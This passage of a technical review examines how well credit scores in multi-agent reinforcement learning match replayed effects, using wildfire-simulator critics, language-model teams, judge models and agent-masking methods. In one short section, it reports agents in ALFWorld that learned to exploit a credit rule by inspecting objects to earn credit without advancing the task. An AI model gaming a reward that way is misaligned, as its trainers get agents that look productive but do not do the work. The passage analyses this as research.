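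### Why noise makes the ratios too small

More replays made the critics look worse:

| Replays per action | Moments | Critic's error / error of zero credit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | First set, mostly late in the episode | 9–16 |
| 16 | Earlier in the episode | 11–23 |
| 64 | First set | 20–31 |
| 64 | Earlier | 20–42 |
| 256, critic 4 only | Earlier | 34 |

The critics were the same in every row. The change comes from noise in the replay credit, which adds the same amount to both squared errors. If $g$ is the critic's true error, $a$ the true size of the credit and $v$ the noise variance, the measured ratio is on average about

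$$\sqrt{\frac{g^2 + v}{a^2 + v}}$$

Suppose the credit has a true size of 1 and the critic is off by 30, so the true ratio of error to credit is 30. If the replay noise has a standard deviation of 2, the measured ratio is √(904/5), or about 13, because the noise makes the small credit look much bigger but hardly changes the large error. Sixteen times as many replays reduce the noise to 0.5 and raise the measured ratio to about 27.

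For critic 4, the ratio at the earlier moments rose from 20 with 16 replays to 34 with 256. At 256 replays its measured credit was about twice the size of its noise, so removing the remaining noise would raise the ratio to roughly 39. That correction is rough because the interval for the signal-to-noise ratio was wide, and its two ends give corrected ratios of 36 and 82.

Noise in the reference makes the critics' credit look less inflated, so the finding that this credit is much too large does not depend on a precise reference. The exact factor is uncertain, and each figure is based on only eight moments.

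### Credit where nothing changed

In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, depending on the critic, none of the 20 actions changed the return in any of the 16 replays, yet the critic still gave the actions different credits. In one case, at step 96 of an episode limited to 100 steps, one action's credit was equivalent to 25 burned cells, about 40 times the typical replay credit for that critic.

Some of these cases probably involved a real effect that the replays missed. If an action changes the outcome in 5% of futures, 16 replays have a 44% chance of missing the effect, and the number of these cases did fall with 64 replays. These cases were rare at the earlier moments, so most of the clear false credit occurred late in the episode, where a viewer who watched the recording to its end would see a lot of it.

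### Rankings that barely depend on the agent

One of Moghaddasi's checks needs no replays. At each moment, he correlated the critic's ranking of the 20 actions for one agent with its ranking for every other agent. The median correlation was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all four critics.

Hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft thus got almost the same ranking, although they have different tools and positions. Moving north, for example, should be good for a crew south of the fire and bad for one north of it. Untrained critics of the same design also had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so the similarity comes from the network's design or starting weights, and training did not remove it.

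Changing the critic's design and training can make the rankings more varied. In a trial with three training runs, critics had a separate output layer for each agent type and were also trained on replayed outcomes of actions the agents had not taken. Their correlations were between 0.14 and 0.30. With separate output layers alone, the rankings were nearly identical in two of the three runs. More varied rankings are not necessarily more accurate.

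We still don't know whether the original rankings were right for any particular agent. The average rank correlations between the critics' credit and the replay credit were between −0.04 and 0.07, and similarity was between 0.09 and 0.28. The replays were so noisy that even a perfect critic could have scored badly, so these very low numbers don't settle the question. Moghaddasi's results show that the credit has the wrong size and hardly distinguishes between agents, but not whether the critics resemble critic A, with the right order and inflated numbers, or something worse.

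### When size does not matter

The size of a credit score is arguably irrelevant. PPO, the training algorithm in FLARE, rescales the credits in every batch of experience to a standard size, so multiplying them all by 10 would change nothing. By this argument, Critic A would train a policy exactly as well as a perfect critic. Moghaddasi makes this point, so he also compared the credits after rescaling.

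The objection is right about learning, and training can even tolerate some errors in how credits are ranked. As Zhang notes, shifting all the credits at one moment by the same amount doesn't harm learning on average, although it could make a trivial moment look more important than a decisive one.

A credit shown as an explanation misleads the viewer if its size is wrong, as when digging saved two cells but the display shows 20. Showing only colours, without units, would help if the critic inflated every credit by the same factor. But the critic also gives a credit of 25 cells where nothing changed and the correct credit is zero, and rescaling can't correct that. The end of an episode could still look as eventful as the moment when a crew stopped the fire.

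Moghaddasi looked for a single correcting factor by fitting one on seven of a critic's eight moments and applying it to the eighth, repeating this for each moment. The fitted factors were between 0 and 0.024, so they removed at least 97.6% of the critic's credit. The corrected scores had 0.99 to 1.04 times the squared error of zero credit, which made them no more useful than zeros. The reference was too noisy for this to prove that the scores contained no information. But anyone who wants to display such scores would have to show that a correction works, and this one did not visibly help.

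### Ranking messages in a team of language models

FLARE's replays could show whether scores were the right size, but not whether they were in the right order. Chen and colleagues checked the order of scores in their two-agent team, which consisted of a Reasoner and an Actor. They trained a critic to read the problem and a plan and predict how often the team would succeed with that plan.

The critic was a small pretrained language model. Its training data came from 400 decisions, with four plans per decision and four continuations per plan, for a total of 6,400 continuations. Chen and colleagues tried six configurations, kept the one with the lowest error on a held-out fifth of the training problems, and retrained it on all 400 decisions. They had it rank the four plans at each of 100 new decisions and compared its rankings with a reference based on 16 new continuations per plan.

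| What ranks the plans | Average rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Learned critic | 0.29 |
| Four replays per plan | 0.69 |
| A second set of 16 replays per plan | 0.73 |

The results for the critic and the four replays cover the same 79 decisions, the ones where the reference and both estimates gave a ranking. The last row covers 88 decisions, but restricting the replay comparisons to 75 common decisions changes little, giving 0.70 for four replays and 0.76 for 16.

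The critic's rankings were better than chance, but much worse than those from a few replays. Noise in the reference explains little of the shortfall. If two references correlate with each other at 0.73, a perfect score should correlate with either one at about 0.85, the square root of 0.73.

Chen and colleagues retrained the critic on two and four times as many continuations, but this did not close the gap. The upper end of the critic's 95% interval never exceeded 0.45, while the interval for four replays started at 0.59. A larger critic might do better, since this one was much smaller than the language models whose messages it scored. It was also trained on only a few hundred problems.

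The critic takes less computation than replays because it can score a new plan without running the team. Replaying each of four plans four times takes 16 continuations for a single decision. In a long recording with many decisions, someone might therefore accept the critic's weaker rankings, provided that the display shows how weak they are.

Some critics cannot rank alternative messages even in principle. Chen and colleagues point out that the critic in MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent version of PPO, predicts one value for each situation. Subtracting that value shifts the scores of all messages in that situation equally, so any ranking has to come from the returns.

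The comparison does not test whether the critic estimates the size of gains accurately. A critic could score 0.69 on ranking the plans and still estimate a gain of 40 percentage points where the real gain is 4.

### A judge model and a hindsight score

Credit scores for language model agents often don't come from a value function. Zhang tested two such scores for a single agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld. One came from a judge, a larger language model that read the episode and rated every step −1, 0 or 1. The other was a *hindsight score*, based on the probability a language model assigns to the agent's action when the model's input also includes how the episode ended.

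For each episode, Zhang correlated the scores' order with the order of replay credits based on three replays per action, then took the median over the episodes:

| Score | Median rank correlation | 95% interval | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.114 | 0.027 to 0.168 | 32 |
| Hindsight score | 0.019 | −0.109 to 0.081 | 37 |

The judge's correlation is small but unlikely to be due to chance. When Zhang shuffled the judge's scores within episodes, the median was rarely as high. After correction for testing two scores, the p-value was 0.0024 for the judge and 0.31 for the hindsight score.

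The judge's small correlation does not necessarily mean that it identified which steps mattered. Judges may give higher ratings to certain kinds of actions, or to the final steps of an episode, and those may also have more effect. Zhang subtracted the correlation from one particular shuffle of each episode's scores. The judge's median difference was only 0.026, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.266.

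Both results may also look weak because the reference credits were unreliable. Over the 172 moments that Zhang later replayed more thoroughly, the three-replay credits had a rank correlation of only 0.063 with credits from an independent set of 16 replays, so even an excellent learned score could have matched them poorly.

Against the 16-replay credits, the median was 0.775 for the judge and 0.200 for the hindsight score. The judge's median covers only 13 of 43 episodes, with an interval from 0 to 0.775. The hindsight score's covers 23, with an interval from −0.316 to 0.600. The judge's other episodes dropped out because either its scores or the replay credits in at least one of the compared sets were the same at all four moments. Ties are common when a judge has only three ratings to choose from. There is therefore little support for concluding from the 0.775 that the judge is reliable,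 or from the 0.114 that it is nearly useless.

### Exact Shapley values from an inexact evaluator

In a fourth audit, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASI*, studied a search engine's advertising system, in which a language model answers each request by writing five search queries at once. Each query retrieves some advertisements, the system merges the results, and an auction picks the winners. Only the whole set of five has an observed value, so the queries are like agents with a shared reward.

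Cheng and colleagues credited each query with its exact Shapley value, calculated from all 31 possible groups of the five queries. Running the auction 31 times per request would have been too slow for training, so a fixed evaluator estimated the value of each group. It ranked the advertisements from all five queries together once, then filtered that ranking to estimate what each smaller group would have achieved. These estimates can be wrong because ranking a smaller group's advertisements on their own may give a different result.

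They then ran the auction for every group in 1,200 requests, three to seven times each, 117,800 runs in total. The evaluator's estimates and the replays agreed to very different degrees depending on the measure:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Are two queries together worth more or less than the sum of each alone? | 92% |
| Does adding a query to a group raise or lower its value? | 59% |
| Which query has the highest Shapley value? | 33% |
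| Similarity of the five Shapley values, median over requests | 0.424 |

The first figure is high partly because two queries often find overlapping advertisements, so they are usually worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Always answering "less" would be right for 64% of pairs.

Every Shapley value is based on the second row, where 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. That figure includes the easy case of adding the first query to an empty group, which cannot lower the value. The evaluator got 98% of those signs right, but only 53% to 63% when the group already contained at least one query. The evaluator and the replays had the same top query for only 33% of requests, compared with about 20% for a random choice.

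Replay noise explains only part of the disagreement between the evaluator and the replays. Where Cheng and colleagues had seven runs of each group, two halves of the runs agreed on 77% of the nonzero signs. Going from one run to seven cut the noise by a factor of about 2.6 but did not improve the evaluator's agreement with the replays. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's errors are the main problem.

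The exact Shapley formula could not correct those errors. At a similarity of 0.424, even perfectly scaled scores would have only about 9% less error than giving every query equal credit.

A different evaluator, which re-ranked the advertisements for each group, raised the median similarity to 0.601. A simpler rule that values each query on its own did equally well with that evaluator, at 0.603. Improving the evaluator mattered more than using the full Shapley formula, even though the reference scores from the replays are also Shapley values, which should favour that formula.

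### Scores nobody seems to have graded

The most detailed of these audits of a multi-agent critic covers only the COMA-style critic, in one simulator. A search of preprints found no replay audit of the credit scores from VDN, QMIX or SHAQ, although one may exist elsewhere. This is a considerable gap because researchers have shown these scores beside recorded episodes.

Existing tests of value decomposition mostly check the team's value. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained networks that split the team's value among agents or small groups of agents, and measured how accurately they learned the values of single-step games. The two-step game of Rashid and colleagues is a similar test. Wang and colleagues, who derived the formula for VDN-style sums, enlarged the networks of VDN and QMIX until they had about as many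 parameters as QPLEX. Neither could represent the payoffs of a small matrix game, so the problem was the restriction on how they combine the agents' values rather than a shortage of parameters. An error in the team's value suggests the credit scores may be wrong too, but these tests don't check whether a correct team value is divided correctly among the agents.

*Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition* (2022) defines an agent's credit in QMIX as how much the team's value rises when the agent's own value rises slightly, and measures how much these credits differ between trained networks. This comparison can show that two networks divide credit differently, but not which of them, if either, is right.

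VDN would be fairly simple to audit by replay. For one agent at a saved moment, an auditor would subtract the learned value of the action taken from that of each alternative, then compare the differences with the replayed changes in return. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constants that VDN can shift between agents. For QMIX, the auditor would first pass each alternative through the mixing network, so that the differences are in units of reward. After the changed action, all agents should keep choosing their highest-valued actions, because the learned values are trained to predict the return from that behaviour.

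SHAQ's scores need a different reference from COMA-style replay credit. Under SHAQ's theory, agents taking their best actions receive equal shares of credit, so its scores could fail a comparison with replay credit only because they measure something else. Testing the claim that they approximate Shapley values would require replaying a saved moment with each group of agents.

FLARE's results do not show how well these methods would do. VDN's sum is much more restricted than a COMA critic, which could make its credit scores less erratic, or more systematically wrong whenever the agents' contributions overlap. FLARE would be a convenient setting for testing this.

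## Acting on the scores: disabling agents, changing actions and training

Researchers can also test a credit score by acting on it. If the score correctly identifies the agents and moments that matter, disabling the top-ranked agent should hurt the team's performance more than disabling another agent. Changing an action at a low-scoring moment should turn more failed episodes into successes than changing one elsewhere, and training on the score should produce a better team. These tests measure whether a score is useful, not whether it matches a causal effect. The results also depend on the intervention itself. A new action may help at almost any moment of a failed episode, so an improvement supports the score only if the same change helps less at moments chosen without the score.

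### Letting agents act at random

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMAI, a method that looks for agents that can act at random without reducing the team's reward much, and treats the others as important. EMAI needs only the trained team's observations and actions, so it also works without access to the team's value function.

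EMAI pairs every agent with a masking agent, a second policy that decides at each step whether to keep the agent's action or *mask* it, which means replacing it with a random one. The trained team stays frozen while the masking agents learn. Their objective is to minimise

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi^\theta)|$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the team's normal expected reward, estimated from 500 episodes, and $J(\pi^\theta)$ is its expected reward with masking. They also earn a small bonus for every agent they mask. Without the bonus, they could reduce the difference to zero by never masking anyone, as Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, point out for StateMask, an earlier method of the same kind for single agents. An agent's importance is the probability that its masking agent leaves it alone. If EMAI masks a crew with probability 0.9 and an aircraft with probability 0.2, the aircraft counts as more important.

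To compare EMAI with other methods, Chen, Wang and colleagues used the *relative reward difference*:

$$\text{RRD} = \frac{|R_e - R_o|}{|R_r - R_o|}$$

$R_o$ is the team's normal reward. $R_e$ is its reward when the agent that the method ranks highest at each step acts at random, and $R_r$ is its reward when a randomly chosen agent does so instead. If the team normally earns 20, but earns 14 when the top-ranked agent acts at random and 17 when a randomly chosen agent does, the RRD is (20 − 14)/(20 − 17) = 2. A method that ranks agents no better than chance should have an RRD of about 1.

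The experiments covered seven tasks: three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. EMAI had the highest RRD in all of them, 11% to 118% above the three other methods. One of these methods ranked agents by the values that QMIX or a similar algorithm had learned for them. In the largest battle, where 27 soldiers face 30, the RRDs of all three other methods were close to 1 or lower, so choosing the agent with the highest learned value was no better than choosing one at random.

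This is one of the few tests that use an intervention to check the scores from value decomposition, but it uses those scores in an unfavourable way. An agent's value includes reward that the team would collect whatever the agent did, and QMIX's values are not comparable between agents. A fairer score from the same network would be the predicted team value of the agent's chosen action minus the average over all its actions, since that difference predicts how much the team would lose if the agent acted at random.

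### What a high RRD supports

EMAI's advantage over two of the other methods probably comes partly from the choice of measure. EMAI is trained to find agents that can act at random with little loss of reward, and the RRD measures the loss of reward when an agent acts at random. Those two methods had no such training. The third, StateMask, did, but it learned to mask each agent separately, treating the teammates as part of the environment. The result is still informative, because a poorly trained EMAI could have failed the test. But it only supports the claim that EMAI is good at finding an agent whose random actions change the team's reward, not that its probabilities match a difference reward or a Shapley value. The RRD also ignores the order of all agents below the first.

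The random comparison may be too easy or too hard to beat. If it picks a new agent at each step, each of the 27 soldiers acts at random only about once in 27 steps, while a method that keeps choosing the same soldier disables that soldier for the whole battle. These disturbances could have different effects even if the method had chosen its soldier arbitrarily. A better comparison would keep the method's sequence of choices but randomly reassign the soldiers' identities in each episode.

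Random actions also put the team in situations it may never have met. A football player with the ball may suddenly run the wrong way, and teammates who have only played with competent partners may respond badly. The loss then reflects both what the player normally contributes and how well the others cope with a partner acting at random. Because some agent acts at random at every step, these situations accumulate over the episode, so a large total loss does not confirm that EMAI marked the right agent in any particular frame.

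Because the RRD is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether masking an agent raised or lowered the reward. An agent whose random actions raise the reward from 20 to 26 gets the same RRD as one whose random actions lower it to 14. Cheng, Wu and colleagues prove that masking cannot raise the expected reward if, in every situation, random actions are on average no better than the policy's own. That assumption is reasonable for a well-trained agent but fails for one that regularly gets in its teammates' way.

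Redundant agents are a harder problem. Take the two crews that can each save 10 units of forest by wetting the same cell, and suppose that a crew acting at random never wets it and that the bonus is 1 per masked crew:

| Who acts at random | Units saved | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A only | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B only | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| A and B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best solution masks exactly one crew, and it makes no difference which. EMAI would then rate one crew as important and the other as unimportant, although they are interchangeable. EMAI may not find this solution, because it combines the masking agents' values with non-negative weights, as QMIX does, and such a network cannot exactly represent a case where masking crew A is right only if crew B keeps working. The RRD would not reveal the problem either, because disturbing only the supposedly important crew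 does not reduce the team's reward.

### Marked replays, attacks and patches

Chen, Wang and colleagues also showed 36 people replays with the top-ranked agents marked, and asked which method's explanations matched their intuition and helped them understand the team's policy. The researchers report that 75% found EMAI's explanations closer to human intuition and 58% found them helpful for identifying flaws in the strategy. This suggests that viewers like the markings. In the football replays, EMAI marked the player with the ball, then the player running to receive it, then the scorer. A viewer would probably choose the same players without knowing what the team would lose if those players acted differently.

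Two further tests examined whether the rankings had practical uses. In the first, the researchers attacked the team by adding noise to the observations of the top-ranked agent at each step. In the 27-soldier battle, this lowered the reward by 1.41 when they picked the agent with EMAI and by 0.35 to 0.48 when they used the other methods. Attacks guided by EMAI also lowered the reward most in the other six tasks. Since attackers would disturb agents in this way, the result is direct evidence that EMAI is useful for planning attacks.

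In the second test, the researchers tried to improve the team using observations and actions of important agents, recorded in successful episodes. Whenever the top-ranked agent met a similar situation, they replaced its action with the recorded one. This raised the reward in the 27-soldier battle by 1.11 with EMAI's ranking and by 0.84 to 0.90 with the others. Measured by the RRD, those other rankings were about as good as random choice, so roughly four fifths of the improvement may come from the recorded actions, regardless of which agent receives them. A comparison with a randomly chosen agent would have settled this, but the published results for attacks and patches don't include one.

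### Changing one action in a failed episode

Zhang included the missing comparison in a test on 30 failed episodes from ALFWorld, the household simulator. Each episode had four candidate moments, with four alternative actions at each. Zhang picked the moment with the lowest score, then used the first bank of 16 replays per action to find the alternative that succeeded most often at that moment. The second bank, made of new replays, was used to measure how often that alternative succeeded.

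Zhang compared the judge and the hindsight score with the policy's confidence, meaning the average log-probability it had assigned to the words of its action, and with a random choice of moment:

| What chose the moment | Success repeating the original action | Success with the new action | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.54 |
| Lowest hindsight score | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.54 |
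| Lowest judge score | 5.4% | 10.4% | 5.00 |
| Random choice | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.13 |

Some episodes succeed when they are just tried again, and repeating the original action controls for this. Confidence and the hindsight score both gave a gain of 8.54 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 20.6 after adjusting for several comparisons. This is good evidence that the new actions helped. The two results are not independent confirmations, because both scores gave the same moment in 23 of the 30 episodes.

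That gain does not test the score, because the new action came from the replays. Trying four alternatives at any moment and keeping the best could also produce a gain, without using the scores. A test of the score has to choose alternatives in the same way at moments picked by score and moments picked at random, then compare the final success rates. In this comparison, confidence and the hindsight score beat the random choice by 3.33 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3), and the judge beat it by 3.54 points (interval 0 to 9.0). These results are compatible with either no benefit or a large one. Confirming a gain of about 3 points would probably take at least a hundred failed episodes.

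Zhang also calculated what would happen on average if one chose among the four moments at random, instead of relying on a single random draw. The new actions would then succeed 7.9% of the time and the original ones 4.1%. This splits the 8.54 points into three parts:

- 2.34 points come from a higher success rate at the chosen moments than at an average one. The interval for this part runs from about −2.8 to 8.7.
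- 3.75 points come from replacing the action at an average moment.
- 2.45 points come from a low starting point, because repeating the original action worked less often at the chosen moments than elsewhere.

The low starting point makes the gain look bigger without making the agent succeed more often. The judge's moments had the highest success rate in the table but a much smaller gain, because the original actions did better there.

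*CARL* (2025) reports that, for an agent that answers questions by searching, drawing a new action has almost no effect on the outcome at more than half of all moments. A good score should therefore be able to pick out influential moments more often than random choice does. Cheng, Wu and colleagues compared a ranking with random choice in further training. They restarted single agents from a mixture of normal starting points and moments that their version of StateMask ranked as critical, and the agents improved more than when they restarted from randomly chosen moments. This supports using the ranking to choose where agents practise.

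Even a reliable repair does not identify a unique cause, because several different edits could each repair the same failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose which step had made a team fail, edited the plan or instruction there, and reran the team from that step. In two sets of tasks, 18% and 28% of the failed attempts became successes. In one recording, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. Correcting either agent might have been enough, so a successful correction of one would not show that the other was not at fault.

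### Training a team on the scores

Training is the most common test of a credit method. Moghaddasi trained eight teams in the wildfire simulator with each of four signals, using the same learning algorithm throughout, and tested every team on the same 30 new fires. The burn score is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. The table gives the interquartile mean, an average over the middle half of the eight teams. The last column shows results after two rule changes, which made ground crews carry and refill their water and let firelines start from burned ground:

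| Training signal | Burn score | Burn score after both rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Count of cells treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| One-step replay credit | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Credit from a learned critic | 27.0% | not reported |

Moghaddasi paired the teams by random seed. One-step replay credit beat each of the other three signals in all eight pairs, and it outscored the shared reward by an average of 5.76 points, with an interval from 3.65 to 7.73. This is strong evidence that one-step replay credit is a useful training signal in FLARE.

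The learned critic's result is harder to interpret because four of its eight teams had become *saturated*. The raw scores from which the policy calculates its action probabilities had all moved outside the permitted range of −10 to 10, so further training no longer changed the policy. Two of these teams ended up with the same fixed action and had identical results on all 30 fires. Saturation does not fully explain the result, however. Without the limit, most of the retrained teams kept learning, but all eight still let more burn than their counterparts with the shared reward (27.3% against 26.6%). Training the critic on replayed one-step outcomes of untaken actions did not help.

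Chen, Sun and colleagues used replay credit to train their two-agent team of language models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the team solved 82.8%, averaged over five training runs. This was 8.3 points higher than the stronger of the two baselines, MAGRPO, which gives every message in an episode the same score and reached 74.5%. The other baseline, MAPPO, uses a learned critic and reached 69.3%. On two easier sets, replay credit and MAGRPO both scored above 93% and were within 0.2 points of each other.

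The gain on MATH500 is substantial, but it can't be attributed to the credit assignment alone. Replay credit used a tree of two plans with four solutions each, while the baselines used eight independent runs, so the methods also learned from different data. Answers had to fit into 512 tokens, so some of the gain could come from learning to write shorter solutions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a single training run per method, replay credit improved on the untrained team by 2.26 points over four sets of problems, compared with 1.17 for MAPPO.

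Credit from deleting an agent has given smaller and less consistent gains. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) credited one agent, the Thinker, with the team's result minus the result when a second agent, the Solver, worked alone. With one training algorithm, this beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. On AMC23, a smaller set, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5.

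Mathematics scores can rise even when the reward carries no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen many of the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found gains from random rewards for this model, but little benefit or even harm for a Llama model. These results show that better performance after training is poor evidence that the training signal was right. They do not account for the 8.28 points, however, because the baselines learned from the same correct answers.

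### Shuffling the credit

A more direct test is to give the same credits to the wrong steps. If training works equally well, the benefit did not come from crediting the right ones. Three recent studies of single language model agents ran this control:

| Task | Credit in its original place | Credit shuffled within each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in ALFWorld | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| Questions about medical images, smaller model | 73.6% | 72.9% |
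| Questions about medical images, larger model | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| Customer service in a simulated shop | 0.499 | 0.513 |

The ALFWorld result comes from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which scores how critical each step is and uses that score to set the weight of the step's own credit. Shuffling those scores lowered performance by more than 8 points, so their placement mattered. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026), which covers the medical images, correct placement added less than one point on familiar kinds of questions.

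*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from choosing which steps to credit in its shop experiment. The researchers compared crediting the steps that had brought the shop's database closer to the correct final state with crediting random steps. The table shows how well the agents then met the tasks' requirements, on a scale from 0 to 1, over four training runs. Spreading the credit evenly over all steps did better than either, scoring 0.563 over five runs.

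Accurate credit may still be useful for training. An agent in the shop has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before it can make an exchange, but only the exchange changes the database. The progress score therefore gave no credit to the look-ups, although the exchange was impossible without them. To isolate the effect of placement, Zhou and colleagues trained all versions on the same episodes for a single update, so the result may also differ over longer training.

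### Useful without being faithful

A score can be wrong about contribution and still help, as the local count does in FLARE. It also rewards duplicated and useless work near the fire, but teams trained on it beat teams trained on the shared reward in all eight pairs, probably because it draws crews towards the flames, where they can help. Even the one-step replay credit, the most successful signal, misses an action's later effects.

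Such shortcuts can stop working as agents learn to exploit them. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tested a rule in ALFWorld that credited each step unless it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result. The rule helped at first, then led to worse results than training without it. The agents had learned to look around, examine objects and check what they were carrying, which earned credit without advancing the task.

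A score can also provide exactly the right learning signal on average and still mislead a viewer. Policy-gradient training changes the probability of each action in proportion to its credit. If one adds the same number $b$ to the credit of every action at a moment, the expected update changes by

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\; b = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, and $\nabla$ is the direction in which training would change the policy. Li and colleagues use this result to justify their deletion credit. The number they subtract, the Solver's result when working alone, does not depend on what the Thinker wrote.

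Suppose a crew digs or waits with equal probability at two moments:

| | Credit for digging | Credit for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| First moment | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Second moment | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Second moment with 5 added | +5.1 | +4.9 |

The last two rows have the same expected effect on training, since digging is better by 0.2 in both. But a viewer who sees +5.1 beside the second moment and +1.0 beside the first would conclude that the second mattered more, even though the choice there made only a tenth as much difference. Waiting would also appear helpful. The added number makes training noisier, so a large one could slow learning, but nobody could tell from a successful training run that the scores rank the moments wrongly.

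Faithful credit can still be of little use for training. Suppose a fire goes out only when two crews wet the same cell. A crew that tries alone changes nothing, so its difference reward is correctly zero, and neither crew is encouraged to start. Moghaddasi describes an earlier method, D++, designed for such tasks. It adds imagined copies of an agent and measures how the team's score would change with their help. A crew could then get credit for wetting the cell alone, because it and a copy would have put out the fire together. That credit may teach the crews to cooperate, but it would be wrong as an account of the recorded episode, since the copy was never there.

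## From a matching score to an explanation of how the policy decides

Suppose an aircraft gets a credit of two cells for dropping water, and many replays confirm it. We then know that the team saves two more cells if the aircraft drops water at that moment than if it does nothing. We still don't know why the aircraft dropped it there. In a replay, the experimenter sets the action, so the measurement doesn't depend on why the policy chose it.

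### Two aircraft with the same credit

Imagine two aircraft policies in FLARE. One follows the edge of the fire and drops water where the flames are advancing. The other flies the same route in every fire and always drops water at the same places. In one recorded fire, the flames happen to reach a cell on the fixed route just as the aircraft gets there. Each policy drops water on that cell at the last step of the episode and keeps two cells from burning, so each earns a credit of 2.

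More replays would make both credits more precise, but the credits would stay equal. The credits might differ earlier in the episode, because each policy takes over again after the changed action and may send the aircraft somewhere else. That difference would come from what the aircraft do next, so it would not show what made them drop the water.

To tell the policies apart, one can restore the moment, change the fire and let each aircraft choose:

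| Change to the saved moment | Edge-following aircraft | Fixed-route aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drops water on the cell | Drops water on the cell |
| Fire moved six cells east | Flies east without dropping | Drops water on the cell |
| Fire removed | Does not drop | Drops water on the cell |

An aircraft in FLARE sees ten cells in every direction, so the moved fire is still in view. In the next fire, the edge follower will probably be useful again, while the other aircraft will need luck to be useful. Two of Moghaddasi's saturated teams had policies like the second aircraft's. They took the same action whatever the fire did, but one could still measure that action's effect at any moment.

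Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, found a similar ambiguity in the rewards of whole teams. Four agents each chose an action and predicted what the others would choose, and the team earned reward for correct predictions. Some agents saw their neighbours' previous actions, while "blind" agents saw nothing. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules:

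| Agents | Reward with original partners | Reward with two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, recurrent network | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, no memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because a team can succeed by settling on predictable habits. The agents that could see had mostly learned such habits too, and did no better than the blind ones when their partners changed. Agents with observations and memory did learn to use what they saw when they trained from the start with partners that cycled through actions from a random starting point. Agents could therefore earn a high reward with familiar partners either by following habits or by using what they saw.

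### Four questions and the experiments that answer them

| Question | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| What effect did the action have? | The action | The return |
| How did the effect reach the outcome? | The action, while holding later agents or the environment to what they would otherwise have done | The return |
| Which observations affect the choice? | What the agent observes | The chosen action |
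| Which computation produces the choice? | Activations or weights inside the network | The chosen action and later behaviour |

The first two experiments measure the outcome of an action, and the last two measure how the network chose it. Even a complete account of that choice would not show whether a particular drop saved any trees.

### How an effect reaches the outcome

An action can change the outcome directly, by changing the fire, or indirectly, by changing what teammates do next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate these two effects in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

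Let $Y(a,b)$ be the expected outcome of a recorded episode if the agent had taken action $a$, while all agents then acted as they would have acted after action $b$. If "old" is the recorded action and "new" the alternative, the total effect is

$$Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{Y(\text{old},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{through later agents' actions}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{new})}_{\text{through the environment}}$$

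The mixed term $Y(\text{old},\text{new})$ describes a situation that could not occur naturally, in which the agent takes its recorded action but everyone later responds as if it had taken the other one.

For example, suppose an aircraft waited. Had it dropped water, a crew would have left for the next outbreak:

| Aircraft | Crew | Cells saved |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Stays | 20 |
| Waits | Leaves | 16 |
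| Drops water | Stays | 25 |
| Drops water | Leaves | 30 |

The drop would have saved 10 more cells in total. The effect through the crew is 16 − 20 = −4, because leaving is a mistake if the aircraft has not dropped water. The effect through the environment is 30 − 16 = 14.

The environment's part includes more than the 25 − 20 = 5 cells that the drop would gain if the crew stayed. Those 5 cells and the crew's −4 add up to only 1. The other 9 cells of the total effect come from combining the drop with the crew's departure, and the formula assigns them to the environment. Splitting the effect in the opposite order would assign them to the crew and give 5 for each part. The total effect doesn't depend on the order, so it is a firmer result than the split.

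Triantafyllou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the agents' part among individual agents. A group's value is the effect of the change when only its members respond to it and all other agents repeat their recorded actions. They divide the environment's part among later states, according to how much knowing each state's random events would reduce uncertainty about that part.

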